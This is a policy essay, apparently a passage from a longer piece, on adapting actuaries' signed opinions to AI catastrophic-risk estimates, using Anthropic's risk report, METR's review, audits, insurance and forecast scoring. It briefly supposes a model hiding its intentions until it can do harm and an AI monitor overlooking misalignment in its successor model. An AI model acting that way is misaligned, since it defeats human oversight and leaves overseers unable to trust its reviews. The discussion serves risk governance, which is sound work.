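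Nobody seems to have tested whether skill at these smaller forecasts carries over to catastrophes, and a direct test would run into the same shortage of catastrophes. It probably depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If a terrorist got help from a model because somebody had left a filter off, the cause would be an ordinary lapse like many smaller ones. A person who forecasts such lapses well has relevant skill, and a company that has many of them has a higher risk. If a model hid its intentions until it could do serious harm, it might cause few incidents beforehand. The asbestos actuaries had a similar problem, because years of accurately forecasting one kind of claim would not have warned them that lawyers were about to bring another.

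A poor record on small claims is therefore a good reason to distrust someone's estimate of a catastrophe, while a good record is a much weaker reason to trust it. A published record would still be useful, but the executives who approve these estimates don't currently have one.

### When AI does the analysis

Whoever signed would also have to rely on work done by AI. Anthropic has used a model to search about 133 million of its contractors' exchanges for misuse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another. No human could read all that material, so a signer would have to decide when it is safe to rely on an AI's review of it.

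As insurers start to hand reserving work to AI agents, actuaries face the same question. In *Who Signs the Opinion?*, Botchey (2026) argues that the profession's rules on relying on other people's work don't fit AI agents. A junior actuary can explain a decision, makes familiar kinds of mistakes and answers to the same code of conduct. A language model can produce an invented number as fluently as a real one, and the reasons it gives for a choice may be unrelated to how it made the choice.

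Botchey would let an actuary sign only if the agent's work meets three conditions. An agent might, for example, estimate the imaginary insurer's unpaid claims at about $32 million because it has lowered the last growth factor from 1.1 to 1.05.

- **Reproduce.** The actuary must be able to run ordinary, fixed software on the same data and get exactly the same figure. The language model may choose which calculations to run, but it must not produce the numbers itself.
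- **Trace.** A log must show where the 1.05 came from, whether that was an instruction, a setting, something in the data or the agent's own decision. The actuary can then judge the factor on its merits. Botchey gives the agent's explanation no weight as evidence, though it can still suggest what to check.
- **Contest.** The actuary must have the time and skill to put 1.1 back, and the estimate must then return to $39.1 million everywhere in the report, including in the text.

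The third condition is the easiest to lose without noticing. People check a machine less carefully after it has been right for a while, and reviewers may feel pressure to work as quickly as an agent that finishes in minutes. Botchey suggests planting deliberate errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and rules out signing a material opinion on output that nobody has reviewed item by item. Botchey, who builds tools of this kind, presents the scheme as an argument that still needs testing.

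These conditions would be harder to meet for AI risk than for reserves. Another actuary can put the same growth factor into the formula and recalculate the reserve, but a risk rating of "low" doesn't come from a formula. A signer could score the saved transcripts of a test again, but couldn't expect the model to produce the same transcripts if the test were rerun, because its output varies between runs.

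But planted errors would work well. Suppose an outsider had hidden 299 realistic examples of misuse among the contractors' exchanges and Anthropic's search had found every one. By the same arithmetic as before, the signer could be 95% confident that the search missed fewer than 1% of such cases. Somebody could write 299 examples in a few weeks instead of waiting three centuries for them. The result would hold only for misuse that resembled the examples.

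In AI safety, the analyst may also be the model under examination or a closely related one. Unlike a reserving spreadsheet, a misaligned model might have a reason to overlook signs of misalignment in its successor. Even an honest model may share a related model's blind spots. A signer should at least repeat part of the work with another company's model and have people read a random sample of what both models passed as harmless. The human review matters more, because Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults across companies' models.

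## Who would sign an AI risk opinion, and what would it say?

Nobody appears to have proposed a signed opinion on AI risk modelled on the actuary's, though several proposals come close. An article in Lawfare argues for licensing the engineers who build AI, with codes of conduct, a malpractice standard and the threat of losing the licence. This would make engineers answerable for what they build, but it wouldn't require anyone to sign a forecast. Brundage and colleagues want accredited outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes actuaries, but only as users of AI risk estimates, which would help them assess liabilities and set insurance premiums.

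The sample opinion below is therefore an illustration. The signer is imaginary, but the claim comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and most of the evidence and doubts come from METR's review of that report.

### A specimen opinion

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Signer | I am an outside assessor. Anthropic's board appointed me, and I have no financial interest in the company. |
| Claim | The risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field is very low. |
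| Scope | All use of these models, inside and outside Anthropic. I give no opinion on Claude Mythos Preview or on other routes to catastrophe. |
| Date | 27 April 2026. I considered evidence that I received up to that day. |
| Threshold and horizon | "Very low" means a chance below 1 in 1,000 over the next six months. A catastrophe means at least 1,000 deaths. |
| Evidence | METR's tests of the model; months of public use without a credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field; Anthropic's private data on its staff's use of the model and on the model's mistakes. I gave little weight to Anthropic's survey of 16 staff. |
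| Data | Anthropic supplied the private data. I checked it for consistency but did not audit it. |
| Opinion | Reasonable (R) |
| Main uncertainties | AI might speed up research enormously while people still choose its direction. Anthropic treats AI research as an early warning for other fields, but has not shown that AI would automate it first. |
| End of validity | 27 October 2026, or earlier if new tools or training make the model much better at research, if someone credibly reports that it has automated a dangerous field, or if a fact I relied on proves false. |
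| Signature | Name, employer, address, telephone number, email address and date |

The signature block follows NAIC's *2025 P&C Statement of Actuarial Opinion Instructions* (2025). The threshold is invented, because neither Anthropic nor METR put a number on "very low". A signer might reach it by judging that the model has less than a 1% chance of being able to automate a dangerous field, and that there is at most a 10% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe within six months. Multiplying the two gives less than 1 in 1,000. The 10% would be much harder to defend than the 1%, since nobody has seen what happens after AI automates a field.

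The uncertainties are specific, as they must be in an actuary's opinion, and Anthropic could do something about both of them.

The opinion's scope has to be narrow because a signer can only estimate risks that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main limit on analysing catastrophic AI risk is that we cannot list the possible catastrophes. It proposes generating and refining scenarios systematically, which should reduce the number of surprises, but nobody will know by how much. Actuaries also leave out unforeseen kinds of claim, but an AI risk opinion that did the same might omit most of what the public wants to know.

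The specimen would also have been out of date on the day of signing, because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the opinion would not have covered. An opinion on everything the company was using on a given date would be more helpful. METR did something similar in its pilot with four developers, which assessed the AI agents that each company used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A signed opinion could adopt both this scope and the statement about redactions.

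### Two opinions on one rating

The type of opinion depends on which evidence the signer may use. Suppose the signer had only Anthropic's original report. The survey's lowest answer covered everything below 50%, so the chance in the first step could be anywhere in that range. Multiplying it by the same 10% gives up to 5%, or fifty times the threshold. METR also doubted that staff could judge such questions well, because it had found in earlier research that calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's own work are hard to get.

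METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on this evidence. That resembles an actuary's "deficient" opinion, but an actuary who signs one must give the lowest reasonable figure. The survey evidence was too weak to support any figure, so "no opinion" (N) fits better.

After considering its own tests and the months of public use, METR agreed that the risk was very low. That corresponds to a "reasonable" opinion, even though METR was still unsure whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low, as Anthropic argued. A stricter signer might have chosen a qualified opinion that excluded research on weapons and cyberattacks, since METR acknowledged that it lacked expertise in those fields.

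An AI risk opinion should give both letters, N for the developer's case and R for all the evidence. Readers would then know that the developer's argument had failed but that an informed outsider still thought the risk was very low, and the developer would know what to fix. In February, before months of public use had provided some of the outside evidence, a signer might have had to give N for both.

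### When would the signer have to correct it?

Suppose someone had also signed an opinion on the February report's rating for known chemical and biological weapons. That rating did not account for the contractors whose conversations ran without bioweapon filters. The table applies the two tests of the American error rule to that omission, to a mistake METR found in the staff survey, and to a second security failure that The Next Web described.

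| Discovery | Was a fact wrong on the date? | Would the opinion have changed? | In error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filters were off for about 50,000 contractors | Yes | Yes, since Anthropic later changed the rating from "very low" to "low" | Yes |
| Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one | Yes | Probably not, because the other 15 answers were negative | Probably not |
| Contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks | Unclear, because the flaw may have been older than the misuse | Unclear | Only if the flaw existed in February and mattered to the rating |

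The signer would have had five business days to notify the board after concluding that the opinion was in error. Anthropic closed the filter gap in April. If the signer had concluded this on 30 April, the deadline would have been 7 May, fourteen weeks before Anthropic published its correction. The conclusion might have come later, because someone had to search 133 million exchanges first. The rule sets no final deadline for such an investigation as long as the company supports it.

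The rule also exempts assumptions, a loophole that would matter more for AI. A signer could write "I have assumed that the filters cover all outside users" and escape the duty to correct. An AI version should treat whether a safeguard is switched on as a fact, since somebody can check it on the day. The exemption can reasonably apply to how well the safeguard would stop a determined attacker, which is a forecast.

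The rule also doesn't cover events after the opinion's date. An insurer's next opinion covers those within a year, but a year is too long to wait in AI. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. An opinion could name a measure of that acceleration and lapse when the measure passed a stated level. The developer would see the measure first, so it would need a duty to tell the signer.

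### A person or a firm, an employee or an outsider

Discipline works better on a named person than on a firm, because a firm can let whoever wrote a bad opinion leave quietly. But hardly anyone understands biology, cybersecurity and machine learning well enough to judge a whole risk report. American actuaries face a smaller version of this problem when they rely on a specialist's model for a material part of the reserves. The NAIC instructions require them to name the specialist, give the specialist's affiliation and describe the analysis. The signer of an AI opinion could likewise name a specialist for each part of the report.

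However, a lead signer who can't follow the biology would be signing work they can't judge. It would be more honest to start with separate opinions on separate risks, each from someone who understands the subject. Nobody would then vouch for the total risk, which is a real loss because one failure can affect several risks at once.

An AI developer's employees should produce the risk estimate, but an outsider should sign the opinion on it. Employees may own shares in the company, and a colleague's product launch may depend on their answer. An outsider isn't always tougher, however. In insurance, employees warned of material shortfalls more often than consultants did.

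Outside reviewers see less than the company's own staff. METR had to rely on summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the staff it surveyed. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, since a reviewer who hopes for a job at the company is less independent.

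### Who pays the signer?

The developer is the obvious party to pay the outsider. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, thinks this would ruin the opinion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and agencies that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient. Weil expects the same problem with "independent verification organizations", private bodies that a government would license to certify AI developers.

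Lawmakers are already moving towards such bodies. According to Weil, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. In California, a bill that would have shielded certified developers from liability failed.

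The developer could pay for the opinion without choosing who signs it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, lists random assignment of evaluators among the ideas worth studying. A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and pick the signer at random from a list. A developer that disliked its signer could not then hire a more agreeable one.

A lottery needs enough qualified people to draw from, and at present there may be only a few groups with the skill and access, some of them with conflicts of interest. New signers would also spend their first months learning how the company works. Three-year appointments would make this less frequent, and they seem worthwhile even though they would give the signer and the company time to grow comfortable with each other.

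Washington State law lets the insurance commissioner hire another actuary at a company's expense if the company fails to provide the report behind its actuary's opinion or provides an unacceptable one. An AI regulator with the same power could order a second opinion without keeping a large expert staff.

### Who grants the licence, and who can sue?

American regulators share the licensing of actuaries with the profession. The actuarial societies write and mark the exams, and the NAIC decides which credentials to accept. According to the NAIC, its working group reviewed the societies' educational materials in 2019 and again in 2024–2025, and proposed changes to the list of accepted credentials afterwards. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for AI, with an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above it that could revoke accreditation. The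 government would approve the non-profit's standards.

A licence means little until there are agreed methods to examine people on. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models. An exam on those standards might select people who know the wrong things. It would be better to start by licensing individuals for particular claims where someone can soon check their work, such as how well a safeguard resists attack. There is a precedent in insurance, where the American Academy of Actuaries can assess an actuary who lacks the usual credential and approve that person for particular kinds of business.

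Liability is harder, because no signer could pay for a catastrophe. Unlimited liability would drive away anyone with assets to lose, and those who remained would write "no opinion" on everything. Washington's law protects a reserving actuary from claims by anyone except the insurer and the commissioner, unless the actuary commits fraud or wilful misconduct. Copying that rule exactly would leave a gap, because the developer usually wants a low rating and has little reason to sue the person who approved one. The regulator should have its own right to sue a careless signer, up to a cap high enough to be a serious financial loss for the signer. No contract between the signer and the developer should lower that cap.

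Most of the liability should stay with the company that creates the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model law under which frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A favourable opinion would not be a defence, so developers would have a reason to want an accurate one. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so even strict liability gives it little extra reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

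### What should happen when nobody will sign?

A refusal could become public, or it could stop the developer from using the model until a regulator decides. The first option is weak, because a company racing its competitors could publish the refusal and carry on. The second puts great pressure on the signer. If a refusal can delay a product worth billions of dollars, the developer will fight it, and the signer may start looking for reasons to write R.

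A hard rule would also apply very often at first, because the evidence on catastrophic risk is so thin that an honest signer might write N for several of the most capable models in a row. People who want AI development to slow down would welcome that result, but opponents of a slowdown would say, with some justice, that lawmakers had imposed a moratorium without voting for one.

A middle course would give the regulator 30 days to decide after a refusal and bar the developer from expanding use of the model during that time. The regulator would have to publish its reasons. "Use" should include use inside the company. Otherwise the rule wouldn't cover models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company was using internally but did not plan to release. The developer should also have to report disagreements with any signer who leaves, as insurers do, so that it couldn't hide a refusal by waiting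 until the next signer is appointed.

American officials already stop some releases without any such procedure. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A published refusal would at least give the public a reason that other experts could dispute.

### Could a profession form in time?

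The actuarial precedent is discouraging because it took so long. American casualty actuaries founded their society in 1914, but the signed opinion became compulsory in every state only in 1990, some fifteen years after the NAIC recommended it. Washington State's statute on the opinion, which limits the actuary's liability, dates from 2006. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

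Britain has the most developed plan for a profession that checks AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies, with an estimated 12,500 employees, in the British market for AI assurance (measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy). But the government found that the quality of their services was unclear, and that none of the field's existing certificates came from an organization accredited by the national accreditation service.

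The government considered certifying individuals, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting the firms as possible remedies. It preferred to begin with individuals. It judged the market too immature for the other two, partly because certifying a procedure might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Even for individuals, it thought setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature".

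The first steps are modest. The consortium that will lay the foundations started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and its members include the national standards and accreditation bodies. In its initial one-year term, it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills the work requires, and map the information assessors need from their clients. A certification scheme would come later, with AI auditing as a likely first specialism, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). At that pace, Britain will have a voluntary code in mid-2027, but no record of anyone losing a licence for breaking it. Some of the work the plan covers, such as checking algorithms for bias, also has little to do with catastrophes.

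But signing opinions on the most dangerous models would take far fewer than 12,500 people. If five developers each needed an opinion every quarter, that would be 20 a year, compared with more than 1,000 for American insurers. Ten lead signers could cover those 20 by doing two each a year. A regulator could probably find ten people among today's evaluators, safety engineers and actuaries, publish an interim standard, and start within a year or so.

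A profession with only ten members would have trouble disciplining itself. Suspending one would remove a tenth of its capacity, and the other nine would be the offender's friends or competitors. An outside body would have to judge complaints, much as the Financial Reporting Council came to oversee British actuaries after the near-collapse of Equitable Life. A rushed scheme could also let unqualified people sign opinions, as the American rules of the 1980s did.

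### Audits of the whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine a developer's computing hardware, security and decision-making as well as its models. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would check the developer's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

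Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The first corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors get more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at risk across the organization. At the fourth, they could rule out any materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the developers closest to the state of the art. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make them so.

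An audit of this kind would probably have been better than a signature at catching the filter gap. An auditor who traced each route people used to reach the models might have found 50,000 contractors using one of those routes, whereas a signer who relied on the company's list would have missed them. The assurance levels also fix a weakness of the actuary's opinion, which looks the same to the public whether the actuary examined the data thoroughly or merely found them plausible. A signed opinion on AI should state the assurance level of the evidence behind it.

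Checking facts isn't enough to produce a forecast, however. An auditor could confirm that every filter was on and every test result was accurate without having a view on whether the remaining risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. Somebody has to make that judgment, and an audit can leave it to the executives.

### Government evaluators

A government has several advantages over a private signer. It can share secret intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, and the risk depends on that as much as on the model's abilities. Its evaluators don't need the developer's fee. If they find a serious danger, the government can use the law to stop the model, while a private signer can only refuse to sign.

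It can also use that power badly. If officials block a release without stating their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the company has angered the president. ARI proposes that federal law set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework. That would make decisions more predictable, but someone would still have to judge whether a particular risk estimate met the standard. An official could sign that judgment as easily as a private assessor could.

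### Insurers who would bear the loss

Weil would instead require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if the assessment is wrong. Fire insurers backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, because they paid when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. An AI insurer could charge more for a model that was hard to evaluate, demand fixes as a condition of cover, and reassess the price after a major change such as a new training run. It would monitor the developer for as long as the policy ran, whereas a signer's work mostly ends once the opinion is signed.

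This is a better incentive than a signer's fear of discipline, at least for harms that an insurer can afford, but it does much less for the largest ones. Suppose a policy covers up to $10 billion, and a $16 trillion catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year and the public's is $16 billion, so the premium reflects 1/1,600 of the expected harm. Weil accepts that insurance can't price such disasters. The proposal would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, which comes close to a signed opinion.

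Weil is also too confident about the smaller harms. Weil argues that competition pushes insurers to price likely risks correctly because they pay for their mistakes. But insurers also pay for their mistakes in car and workers' compensation insurance, and the underwriting cycle persists in both. HIH bore its own losses until it collapsed. Weil concedes that having money at stake isn't enough, and also wants rules on capital and cost-sharing.

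### Public scoring of forecasts

Another option is to ignore credentials and publish every forecaster's record. Forecasters would give probabilities for events that people can check within months, such as whether testers will break a new safeguard. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If 2 of 20 safeguards fail, someone who gave each a 10% chance of failing scores 0.09, and someone who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.098.

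Scoring is open to anyone, costs little and could start immediately, without an exam or a disciplinary board. It also measures accuracy, unlike any of the actuary's qualifications. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raised the idea of using superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, alongside or instead of specialists.

Scoring forecasts can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, which is the question that matters most. If one forecaster puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and nothing happens, their scores for that question differ by about a millionth. Forecasters also aren't held accountable for bad forecasts, and one who works only from public information would never have heard of the contractors. Scores would be more useful for choosing signers. A regulator could require candidates to build a public record on short-term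 questions before joining the list, and could remove those whose forecasts later went wrong more often than they had predicted.
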